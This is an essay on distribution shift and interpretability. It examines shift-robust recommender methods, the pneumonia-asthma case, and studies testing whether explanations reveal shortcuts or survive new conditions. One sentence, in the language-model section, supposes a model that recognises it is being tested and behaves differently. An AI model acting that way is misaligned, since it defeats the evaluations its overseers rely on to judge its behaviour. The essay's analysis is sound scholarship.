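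It is hard to tell from published results which method is best, because researchers often use different data and put different amounts of effort into the methods they compare with their own. Tamang and colleagues collect the highest reported scores for many methods, but they take each score from the paper that proposed the method and don't rerun the tests. DomainBed's results suggest that many of the differences between such scores would shrink if someone reran the tests.

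### Large gains on constructed shifts

Some recent papers on recommenders report much larger improvements. Zhao and colleagues developed CausalDPO, which combines DPO with a form of invariant learning, and report an average gain of 17.17% over competing methods. They give the example of lockdowns, when demand for medical supplies and fitness equipment rose at the same time. A model might wrongly learn from this that people who want one also want the other.

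A log doesn't usually record which outside conditions affected each choice. CausalDPO therefore groups similar training examples into clusters, treats the clusters as environments, and minimizes:

DPO loss + λ × the difference in the model's outputs between clusters

The difference is zero only if the outputs have the same distribution in every cluster. The theory behind the method compares the model's outputs for the same input under different conditions. But clusters can contain different kinds of customers, who should get different outputs. If one cluster held students and another held parents, a large λ would push their predicted click rates for the backpack toward the same value, and the recommendations would become less personal.

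The table shows how often the right item was in the top ten in three of the tests. Fine-tuning alone means training the same language model on recorded choices without the CausalDPO step.

| Data | How the researchers created the shift | Best competitor | Fine-tuning alone | CausalDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp2018 | Test choices balanced by popularity | 1.02% | 1.47% | 1.53% |
| MovieLens-10M | Each user's latest 20% of choices | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.61% |
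| Book-Crossing | Latest 20% of choices, with missing ratings filled in | 0.59% | 0.52% | 0.64% |

On Yelp, CausalDPO's hit rate is 50% higher than the best competitor's, but almost all of the difference comes from fine-tuning alone. The CausalDPO step adds only 4%, compared with 23% on Book-Crossing. On MovieLens it adds either 11% or 5%, because Zhao and colleagues report CausalDPO's hit rate as 0.61% in one table and 0.58% in another. They also claim an average gain of 24.06% over the best competitors on MovieLens, but the calculation that reproduces their Yelp figure gives about 15.8%.

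CausalDPO looks even better when compared with ordinary DPO, with a hit rate on Book-Crossing more than three times DPO's 0.19%. But fine-tuning alone reached 0.52%, so a shop could have got most of that improvement by leaving out DPO.

These tests also differ from deployment. In the Yelp test, users choose popular and unpopular items equally often, unlike a real shop's customers. Zhao and colleagues split MovieLens separately for each user, which allows the kind of data leakage that Ji and colleagues measured. For Book-Crossing, a matrix factorization model filled in the missing ratings, so a recommender can score well partly by matching that model's predictions.

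There is some evidence that CausalDPO helps more when there is a shift. In the tests with a shift, its hit rate was 11% higher than the best competitor's on MovieLens and 8% higher on Book-Crossing, compared with 3% and 4% in the tests without a shift. The added step made training take about 20% longer.

### Separating stable from changing preferences

These methods depend on telling lasting preferences apart from temporary ones. Wang and colleagues prove that no amount of data makes this possible without restrictions on the model, because two models can make the same predictions in every case and still separate the two kinds of preference differently.

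For example, one model might represent students' interest in the backpack as two numbers, a stable 4 and a seasonal 6, and add them to predict August's 10%. In the harsher October the seasonal number is 0, so the model predicts 4%. Another model might store 10 and 6 in August and 4 and 0 in October, and predict using only the first number. Both models fit both months perfectly. But if the shop took August's first number to be the lasting preference, it would expect an out-of-season click rate of 4% with the first model and 10% with the second.

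Wang and colleagues' method, CILER, restricts the model so that only one division fits the data, apart from harmless relabeling. Their proof requires strong assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means for the shop |
|---|---|
| Only the mix of recorded customer features changes, and only within the range of the training data | October can bring more parents, but students with the same features must respond as before |
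| Hidden conditions vary enough with those features | The shop needs to record many kinds of customers |
| The model has the right type of distribution, the right type of equation and the right order of causes | Someone has to know the general form of the way conditions affect taste |
| Different preferences lead to different product scores, which the shop could work out from enough choices | Two customers with different tastes can't have identical scores for every product |

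The last three assumptions allow the model to separate the preferences, and the first allows the shop to rely on the model in deployment. The harsher October violates the first assumption because students' taste changes while their recorded features stay the same. Adding the month as a feature wouldn't help in the first October, since the training data would contain only August.

The second assumption can also be demanding. If there are k hidden conditions and it takes m numbers to describe how each one varies, the customers' features must take at least m × k + 1 suitably different values. A normal distribution takes two numbers to describe, so seven normally distributed conditions would require 15 values. A shop that records only whether a visitor is a student or a parent has two values, enough for one condition described by one number.

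Wang and colleagues tested the second assumption on artificial data, where they knew the true hidden variables. The correlation between the recovered and true values averaged 0.64 when the features varied enough and 0.55 when they didn't. The extra variation helped, but recovery was still far from complete.

In tests with a shift, CILER beat 13 other methods on all 12 measures, improving on the best competitor by 2.7% to 25.6%. The largest gain was on data from Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, where the shift was between weekdays and weekends. There, the share of relevant items in the top 100 recommendations rose from 5.8% to 7.3%, on a test set drawn from only 6,944 interactions. On Yelp data split by region, the gains were about 3%. Without a shift, CILER did slightly worse than the best competitor on both datasets. Wang and colleagues used splits that other researchers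 had released, so they didn't choose the shifts to suit their method. However, they can't check the assumptions on real data, because nobody observes the hidden conditions.

Averaging predictions over the conditions a customer might be in, as CILER does, might be useful even if the assumptions fail. When Wang and colleagues replaced this average with a single condition, the share of relevant items in the top 50 on Meituan fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. Suppose the shop thinks students are equally likely to have August's taste or the harsher October's. Their expected click rate for the backpack is 7%, so the shop would show it to them. With DRO, the shop would plan for the worst case of 4% and show them the lunchbox.

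In *GenCAR*, Wang and colleagues report even larger gains in the share of relevant items recommended: 11.0%, 19.1% and 43.5% on three datasets. The gains are over the model GenCAR builds on, not over its best competitor. GenCAR uses a language model to suggest what customers would choose under new conditions, then trains on those suggestions. It assumes that customers' stable preferences, and the way preferences and conditions lead to choices, stay the same.

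GenCAR also limits the expected share of unsuitable products among its recommendations, but it relies on the language model to classify products as suitable or unsuitable. If the model classified the backpack as suitable for students who no longer wanted one, GenCAR could stay within its limit while the students ignored its recommendations.

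## Why the mismatch leads people to ask for interpretability

Robust training always assumes that something will stay the same, and the shop can't use August's log to check that assumption. A manager might be able to judge whether it will hold if she knew what the model's predictions depended on. For example, she would know when an advertising campaign that the model relied on was due to end. Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out what a model's predictions depend on.

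Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when accuracy on a test set doesn't match what matters in deployment. The argument starts from the test score, which requires only the model's predictions and the recorded responses. The score measures how well the model does on data like its training data, so people who also ask for an interpretation must want to know something the score doesn't measure.

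Sometimes the goal in training differs from the goal in deployment. An employer wants a hiring model to choose productive people legally and ethically, but legality and ethics are hard to express as a number that training can increase. The shop's recommender has the same goal in both, but the conditions differ.

People who hand a decision over to a model care which cases it gets wrong, as well as how often. They lose nothing by handing over if it errs only where a person would err too, but someone should keep checking if it makes mistakes a person would avoid. Lipton points out that if trusting a model only meant expecting it to be accurate, high enough accuracy would justify trust, and interpretability would add nothing.

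This explains why people ask for interpretations, but it doesn't show that an interpretation would give them what they need. For that, they have to correctly identify what the model depends on and know whether the same relation will hold in deployment.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose the shop runs a back-to-school banner in August on a website for students. Every student arrives through the banner and no parent does. The shop trains two models on the log. One relies on whether the visitor is a student, and the other on whether the visitor came through the banner. The two features coincide, so the models make the same prediction on every row and get the same test score, however many visits the shop holds out for testing.

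The shop then takes the banner down, while tastes and the mix of visitors stay the same.

| | Shown to students | Shown to parents | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, either model | Backpack | Lunchbox | 8.4% |
| No banner, student model | Backpack | Lunchbox | 8.4% |
| No banner, banner model | Lunchbox | Lunchbox | 6.0% |

The banner model now treats everyone as a parent. It shows students the lunchbox instead of the backpack, and the shop loses 4 clicks per 100 student visits.

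Whether August's log was representative depends on what "representative" means. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) distinguishes several meanings, including a proportionate match between sample and population, and coverage. The log had the same proportions of students and parents as the later visitors, but it lacked coverage because it contained no students who had arrived without the banner.

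Real features rarely coincide exactly. Suppose that 5% of students arrive without the banner and 5% of parents arrive through it. The two models' average squared errors on the backpack are then 0.0730 and 0.0731. The shop would need about 10,000 held-back visits for that difference to reach 2 standard errors, and it would still look too small to matter. But about 300 of those visits would be by students without the banner, who would click on the backpack about 30 times, while the banner model would predict 16. The shop could find the fault in its existing data, but only if it knew to check those students' visits separately.

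If the manager inspected the second model and found that it used the banner, she could check when the banner was due to come down. She could also test whether the models used the banner without opening them, by giving each one an invented row for a student who hadn't come through the banner and seeing whether it predicted 10% or 5%.

This would show that the models disagree, but not which is right. If every student came through the banner, August's data fit two explanations equally well. Students may like backpacks, or people who respond to back-to-school advertising may. Under the second, students who arrive without the banner might be no more interested than parents. The manager has to decide from what she knows about students, or take the banner down for a few days and count the clicks.

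A model may also rely partly on each feature. In August, students' click rate for the backpack is 5 points above parents'. A linear model with a small penalty on large weights would assign 2.5 points to being a student and 2.5 to the banner. Without the banner, it would predict 7.5% for students, which is too low but still above the lunchbox's 6%, so it would keep recommending the right product.

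Inspecting the student model would not have warned the shop about the harsher October, when students lose interest in the backpack, because the model relies on a sensible feature and the relation it learned was true in August. Someone who knew from the school calendar that students buy their bags before term might have expected the drop in interest.

The banner model would do better in that October. With the banner gone, it would show students the lunchbox and get 6 clicks per 100 student visits, while the student model would show them the backpack and get 4. A manager who had inspected both models in August and kept the student model because its reasons were better would have gotten fewer clicks.

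### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how medical researchers in the mid-1990s came close to testing a model with a similar fault on real patients. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature.

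Another team member's system, which learned readable rules, was less accurate. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the researchers asked doctors about the rule, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, so they usually admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. The care worked so well that these patients were less likely to die than others.

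Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it, while 11% of other patients die. A model trained on hospital records would predict a 5% risk of death for asthma patients, and the prediction would be accurate on held-back records. If a hospital then used the model to decide whom to send home, it would send asthma patients home, and 20% of them would die. Using the model would have caused a concept shift, because the patients and their recorded features would be the same as before, but their treatment, which isn't among those features, would have changed.

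Caruana and colleagues are certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. Nobody confirmed this, but it is likely because the networks fitted the same kind of data more closely. The team could have repaired the networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients, but decided against using them because nobody could tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could find the weight for asthma and change it.

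Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a type of model called a GA2M. It covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, and describes each of them by 46 features. The model calculates each patient's risk as a sum:

log odds of death = baseline + the sum of f(x) for single features + the sum of f(x, z) for some pairs of features

The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. Each f is a curve, or a heat map for pairs, that a doctor can look at separately. An asthma term of −0.5 would lower a typical patient's predicted risk from 10.9% to 6.9%. Changing it to +0.5 would raise the risk to 16.7% without changing any other term.

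The researchers also trained the model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The table gives the AUC on both tasks.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct earlier ones) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

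Like the older models, the GA2M associated asthma with lower risk. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the researchers in the 1990s hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause and recommend investigating before removing these terms.

People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. A relation that seems plausible can be just as fragile. The GA2M predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen nobody had measured, probably because doctors don't order that test for patients who look healthy. If a hospital cut costs by ordering fewer tests, sicker patients would get the same reduction in predicted risk. The curve for heart rate also revealed that the data contained no values between 40 and 120, because the records used 0 for anything normal. At a hospital that wrote down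 every heart rate, most patients would have values absent from the training data.

Repairing the asthma term would probably have lowered the model's test score. Asthma patients in the held-back records died less often, so a model that gave them a higher risk would fit those records worse. Developers who chose between the original and repaired versions by AUC alone would probably keep the dangerous original.

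Caruana argues that whether the pattern is a problem depends on its use. An insurance company can use it to estimate how many patients will survive, as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients the same way, but a hospital can't use it to decide whom to admit. He also warns against just deleting the asthma feature, because a retrained model could pick up much of the same information from other features, such as wheezing, and the mistake would then be harder to see.

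The case is good evidence that a model can pass its test by relying on a relation that using the model would destroy. It is weaker evidence that interpretability saves lives, since the project never deployed the neural networks and nobody knows what harm they would have done. Caruana and colleagues also can't say whether the jumps in their predicted risk curve at ages 67 and 86 reflect something real, such as retirement and a change of insurance, or chance. Some of the curves would change if they added or removed features and retrained the model.

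### When the demand has force

The shop can discover that its banner model has failed without understanding how the model works. Clicks on the lunchbox would match the model's predictions, but showing the backpack to students at random, as in the earlier test with parents, would reveal that they click on it twice as often as predicted. The test would also gain the shop a few clicks. Inspecting the model beforehand would have prevented some lost clicks, but the test was an easy alternative.

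A hospital can't send asthma patients home at random to see how many die because, as Caruana and colleagues note, it is usually unethical to alter patients' care just to collect unbiased data. Ordinary records can't replace that data, since the outcomes in them depend on the treatment each patient received. A hospital therefore needs to find faults before deployment much more than a shop does.

Testing a model on data from elsewhere can also do that, without inspecting it. *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) describes a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. Tests showed that it did well on data from the hospital where researchers had trained it and significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

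Finding out why such a model fails takes more than testing its accuracy. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of them relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. A hospital that knew this would have reason to expect trouble after replacing its X-ray equipment, even if the model had passed a test at several other hospitals.

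Saria and Subbaswamy treat reliability as separate from transparency, and one of the safeguards they describe works on models that nobody understands. For each new case, it checks whether the training data contained similar cases and whether the model was accurate on them. If either condition fails, the system rejects the prediction. In the shop, this check could flag a student who arrived without the banner, because August's log has no such student. It wouldn't flag the asthma patients, because they were in the training data and the model had predicted their risk correctly.

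### Language models and changing prompts

Developers of language models have neither the shop's quick labels nor the hospital's short list of features. A prompt can be any text, and it usually arrives without a correct answer to compare with the model's. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies what happens when prompts change after training.

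They used WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, along with the models' answers. They divided the English prompts by date, type of user and location, and built 192 pairs of training and deployment conditions. For example, a model might be trained on prompts from California and then used on prompts from Tokyo. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on the different training sets to produce 81 models.

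Each of these was then compared with a reference model fine-tuned on prompts like those in the test. Both answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. The researchers also used MAUVE to measure how similar the two sets of prompts were. Its score is near 1 for very similar collections of text and near 0 for very different ones. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

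| What changed | MAUVE | Lost to the reference model | Beat the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons the models lost. It doesn't mean their answers became 73% worse, since a model can lose most comparisons by small margins. In the comparisons over time, the older model lost only about 54%, excluding ties, though it tended to lose more often as the gap between training and testing grew.

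The results for different types of user are harder to interpret. Measured by MAUVE, prompts from different types of user differed slightly less than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost twice as often. The reference models may have had different advantages in the two tests. In the tests over time, a reference model's training data also included prompts from the earlier months. In the tests by type of user, the training data came only from the group being tested, and some frequent users sent the same template repeatedly. A reference model trained on a template would have been well prepared for the next version of it.

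These were small models fine-tuned on at most 10,000 prompts each, so the figures may not apply to a large general-purpose model with far broader training. Seegmiller and Preum conclude that developers need to monitor how prompts change. They don't suggest inspecting the models. A model with billions of parameters has no single weight for "lives in California" that someone could look up and correct.

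If a language model can recognize that it is being tested and behaves differently when it does, its test score becomes a poorer guide to how it will behave in deployment.

### What the law asks for

When Lipton wrote, the European Union was introducing rules that some researchers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. He thought such an explanation would be useful only if people could test its claims and have the decision changed if those claims proved false. Otherwise, an explanation could satisfy people without being correct.

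Later EU laws require less than this of a shop. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 13 will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output, and Article 15 will require them to be accurate and robust. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage but not product recommendation. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms the main parameters their recommenders use and any options people have to change those parameters. This applies to marketplaces that carry other sellers' listings, with exemptions for small companies, but not to a shop that sells only its own stock.

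Such a statement might be "Recommendations depend partly on how a visitor reached the site." That would be true of the banner model, but a customer couldn't tell from it that the recommendations would get worse when the banner came down.

Revealing how a model works can also create a mismatch. Lipton gives the example of credit scores, which the company FICO calculates with logistic regression, partly because people can interpret it. One of the features is a person's debt ratio. Someone who owes $2,000 on a credit limit of $4,000 can cut that ratio from 50% to 25% by getting the limit raised to $8,000. This doesn't make the person more likely to repay, so if enough people do it, a low ratio becomes a weaker sign that someone will repay. Sellers on a marketplace who learned which features raised a product's position could exploit them in the same way.

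### Is testing enough?

Some philosophers argue that accuracy should count for more than explanations, a position Grote calls reliabilism. They point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because experience showed that it did. If medicine accepts a drug based on trials, they argue, it should accept a model based on the same kind of evidence. Requiring a model that people can understand could harm patients if the only such model is less accurate.

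Grote objects that a model's measured performance doesn't carry over to new settings as well as a drug's measured effect does. A model may fail because a hospital uses a different camera or labels its data differently, and neither would change what a drug does in the body. A trial of the model therefore covers a narrower range of conditions than a trial of the drug. This doesn't refute reliabilism, because a hospital could repeat the trial whenever its equipment or procedures changed. But it would have to know which changes require a new trial, and that depends on what the model relies on.

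Testing every possible change isn't practical. With 1,000 features, a developer could test what happens when each one stops being informative, but there are 499,500 pairs of features that might fail together. If the developer knew that the model relies heavily on ten features, there would be 45 pairs to test.

Grote doesn't claim that transparency is necessary or sufficient for good performance under new conditions. Developers could instead train on data so varied that deployment rarely brought anything new, or remove misleading information from the data. He doubts either would be enough in medicine, where datasets are small and there are too many possible shortcuts to remove them all.

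In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that more interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She argues that for important decisions, developers should build models that people can understand from the start, instead of adding explanations to models they can't. A separate explanation may not match what the model does, while the asthma term in a GA2M is part of the model's calculation.

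The hospital results support her view for data with named features. The GA2M was the most accurate model on pneumonia and practically tied for first on hospital readmissions. But the 1990s project faced a trade-off, since logistic regression was well behind the neural networks on one dataset and better interpretable methods came only later. For medical images, Grote thinks simple models may not be feasible and favors neural networks with some interpretable parts, such as a system that reads mammograms by reasoning from earlier cases, as radiologists do.

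Lipton questions whether simple types of model are always easier to understand. He distinguishes a model that a person could work through from start to finish from one whose parts each make sense. The shop's four click rates meet both standards. The GA2M that predicts returns to hospital has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to take in. Caruana and colleagues presented it by listing the six most important terms for each of three patients. A doctor could use such a list to question one prediction, but finding every term that might fail at another hospital would take much longer.

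Recommenders are even harder to interpret, because many of them depend on embeddings whose numbers have no obvious meaning. Lipton describes how Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec tried to give the numbers meaning by training a model of customers' ratings together with a model of the topics in product reviews, so that each number in an embedding also stood for a topic. They could then explain why a product suited a customer by listing the most common words in the topics that matched. A manager who saw "school" and "term" at the top of the list for the backpack would have some reason to expect demand to change in October, but no reason to expect a click rate of 4%.

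## Whether explanations help when conditions change

Seeing "school" and "term" beside the backpack helps a manager only if those words reflect how the model works and she draws the right conclusion from them. She might use an explanation to notice that the model relies on a shortcut, catch a bad prediction for an unusual customer, or predict how the model will treat customers unlike those in the log. Researchers have tested all three uses, but mostly on images, tables and text, and seldom on recommenders.

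### Finding a shortcut nobody expects

In a well-known test, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves using 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. As they intended, it learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Then they showed the same photos with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior around a single case and highlights the parts of the photo that most affected the prediction.

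Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But the students had all taken a machine learning course, and the classifier's two mistakes were already evidence that it was using snow. No comparison group simply looked at the photos a second time, so some students might have changed their minds without the explanations.

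An experiment on text in the same paper is closer to the shop's problem, because the test score favored the wrong model. Two classifiers had learned to tell online posts about atheism from those about Christianity. One relied partly on email headers and authors' names. The researchers had removed many such words from the other's training data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
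|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

People without machine learning expertise saw explanations of both classifiers side by side, for six posts at most, and were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world. In another test, people deleted words that they thought the worse classifier shouldn't use. Three rounds of this, taking about 11 minutes in all, made that classifier much more accurate on the web pages, which none of the participants had seen. The shortcuts were easy to recognize here, since anyone can see that an author's name has little to do with religion in general.

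*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports weaker results with images. The researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some models were sound and others relied on a shortcut the researchers had planted. Only one of the two groups of participants knew that there might be shortcuts. The table gives their median ratings.

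| What people saw | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw highlighted pixels or concept scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, so these explanations helped a little. But they still gave the faulty model a 3, the middle of the scale, which wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from deploying it. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, which suggests they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

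Only people who had a warning and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. A concept score measures how much a prediction depends on a concept someone defined in advance, such as a striped pattern. People will ask for the stripes' score only if they already suspect that the stripes matter.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the explanations without human participants. They trained some models on hand X-rays in which every image from one age group had a hospital tag. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other images usually changed its prediction to that age group, and as sound if it rarely did. They then scored how closely the highlighted pixels matched the tag, with 1 meaning identical images. Faulty models scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, but sound models still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A person who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily reject a model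 that barely used it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the highlighting methods were unreliable even for someone who knew what to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, someone still has to notice it.

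The shop's banner would probably be easier to find than a blurred background, because it is named in the list of features. With thousands of features, the manager would still need a reason to question the banner.

### Catching errors on unusual cases

After a covariate shift, a model may face cases that were rare in its training data. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works notice when it handles such a case badly. It reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people.

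The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the weight it gave each feature, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Any difference in their answers therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

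In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of ten ordinary apartments and two unusual ones with more bathrooms than bedrooms, whose prices the model greatly overestimated. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. Doing so would have helped, because the model's estimates were more accurate than people's own. People who saw the weights were also less likely to correct the model's mistakes on the two unusual apartments.

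A second experiment, with prices closer to the national average, had much the same result. In the third, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The researchers suspected that the weights had been distracting people from the apartments, so in the fourth experiment they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

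The participants were members of the public, and a manager who works with a model every day might cope better with the extra detail. Still, the experiments suggest that a shop should warn her when a customer is unlike those in the log, rather than rely on her to notice while reading about the model. The safeguard that Saria and Subbaswamy describe could give that warning.

### When an accurate explanation stops being accurate

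Suppose the manager says that the banner model "shows students the backpack". Her description fits the whole August log but is wrong once the banner comes down.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of failure in small language models. Researchers often study a model by replacing part of it with something simpler. This helps them predict the model's behavior in new conditions only if the simplified version still behaves like the original there.

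The first models learned to complete strings of brackets, in which each closing bracket must match its opening one. They were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the part that finds the matching bracket, keeping only the four combinations of its numbers that varied most. The simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar arrangements but often differed on new ones, so anyone who studied the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handled them.

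Another simplification restricted the model to using only the earlier bracket it scored as most relevant. This version matched the original well on new arrangements, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. Anyone using it to predict how the original would handle deeper nesting would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

The researchers also trained models on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on the new languages. The largest failures came from one component that helps repeat a name used earlier in the code. After the researchers simplified it, the simplified and original models agreed on 75% of predictions of repeated names in Java and on as few as 61% in another language, so the simplification was a poor description even before the shift. Agreement didn't fall noticeably on Java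 code with deeper nesting.

A simplified version of a model may lose what the model needs only occasionally. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how this can happen in a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When the researchers kept only the two strongest patterns in the network's internal numbers, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four patterns to do better than chance on the hard one. If familiar data rarely required the hard feature, nobody would notice the loss until the data changed.

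Friedman and colleagues suggest that including data from the new conditions when simplifying a model might reduce the gap. The shop can't do this in August because it has no data from October yet.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a much longer one in which almost every number is zero. Ideally, each number in the longer list, called a latent, responds to one recognizable concept. Researchers describe a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, using a phrase such as "mentions of living rooms".

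If latents capture the concepts a language model uses, they should help detect those concepts under new conditions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's internal numbers to answer a question about a text. They trained probes on 113 datasets, using either the latents or the original numbers. With plenty of ordinary data, probes trained on latents did slightly worse on average. They also had no overall advantage when data was scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong.

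The researchers then changed the test data for eight of the tasks. They translated the text in three, used harder examples in two, and altered names or substituted cartoon characters for historical figures in the other three. Each test had 300 changed examples. The probes that used latents often did worse than logistic regression on the original numbers.

In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The latent's description was accurate for the English examples, but would have led a reader to expect it to work in French too.

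Kantamneni and colleagues tried to fix such probes by having another language model rank the latents by relevance from their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on changed data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but they concluded that a third task needed all eight original latents. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. Most of the problem seemed to be that relevant latents stopped working, so removing irrelevant ones couldn't solve it.

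Latents did help the researchers find a shortcut that nobody had planted. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a period, and the human texts with a space. But logistic regression on the original numbers also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on other text, so they could have found the shortcut without the latents.

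Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better under ordinary conditions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Advice that expires when the model is retrained

Some explanations tell people how to get a different decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would approve a loan if their income were $2,000 higher. If the bank retrains its model before the applicant returns, the advice may no longer work, even though it was correct about the old model.

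Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often this happens with tabular data about people. They trained a model on one dataset, generated advice for everyone it rejected, and trained a new model on a later or different version of the data. They then counted how often the new model would still reject someone who had followed the advice. The table gives the failure rate for advice from a method that looks for the smallest change needed to reverse a decision.

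| Type of model | Bail decisions, 1978 to 1980 | School grades, Jordan to Kuwait | German loans, after data corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

The model's accuracy did not predict these failures. For bail decisions, the logistic regression was 94% accurate before retraining and 95% accurate afterwards, yet almost all the advice based on the old version failed. No type of model was reliable across all three datasets. The failure rate also depended on the method. With a second method, which considered only values that already occurred in the data, just 3% of the support vector machine's bail advice failed.

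The shift may not have caused every failure. The school data covered only 129 students in Jordan and 122 in Kuwait, so a model trained on another small group of students in Jordan would probably have invalidated some of the advice too.

Rawal and colleagues explain why advice that asks for the smallest change is fragile. It takes people just past the point where the old model would accept them, so a small movement of that point can undo it. For a linear model whose cutoff moves by a distance δ, they derive:

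share of advice that fails = 1 − e^(−ρδ)

This assumes that the margins by which the advice takes people past the old cutoff are exponentially distributed with an average of 1/ρ. If a bank's advice puts applicants $1,000 above the old income cutoff on average, and the cutoff rises by $500, 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, of the advice fails. With an average margin of $5,000, only about 10% fails, but applicants have to raise their incomes by much more.

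A marketplace that told sellers how to improve their products' positions would face the same choice. It could retrain its recommender often to keep it up to date, but each update could invalidate advice the marketplace had already given.

### Explanations as an alarm

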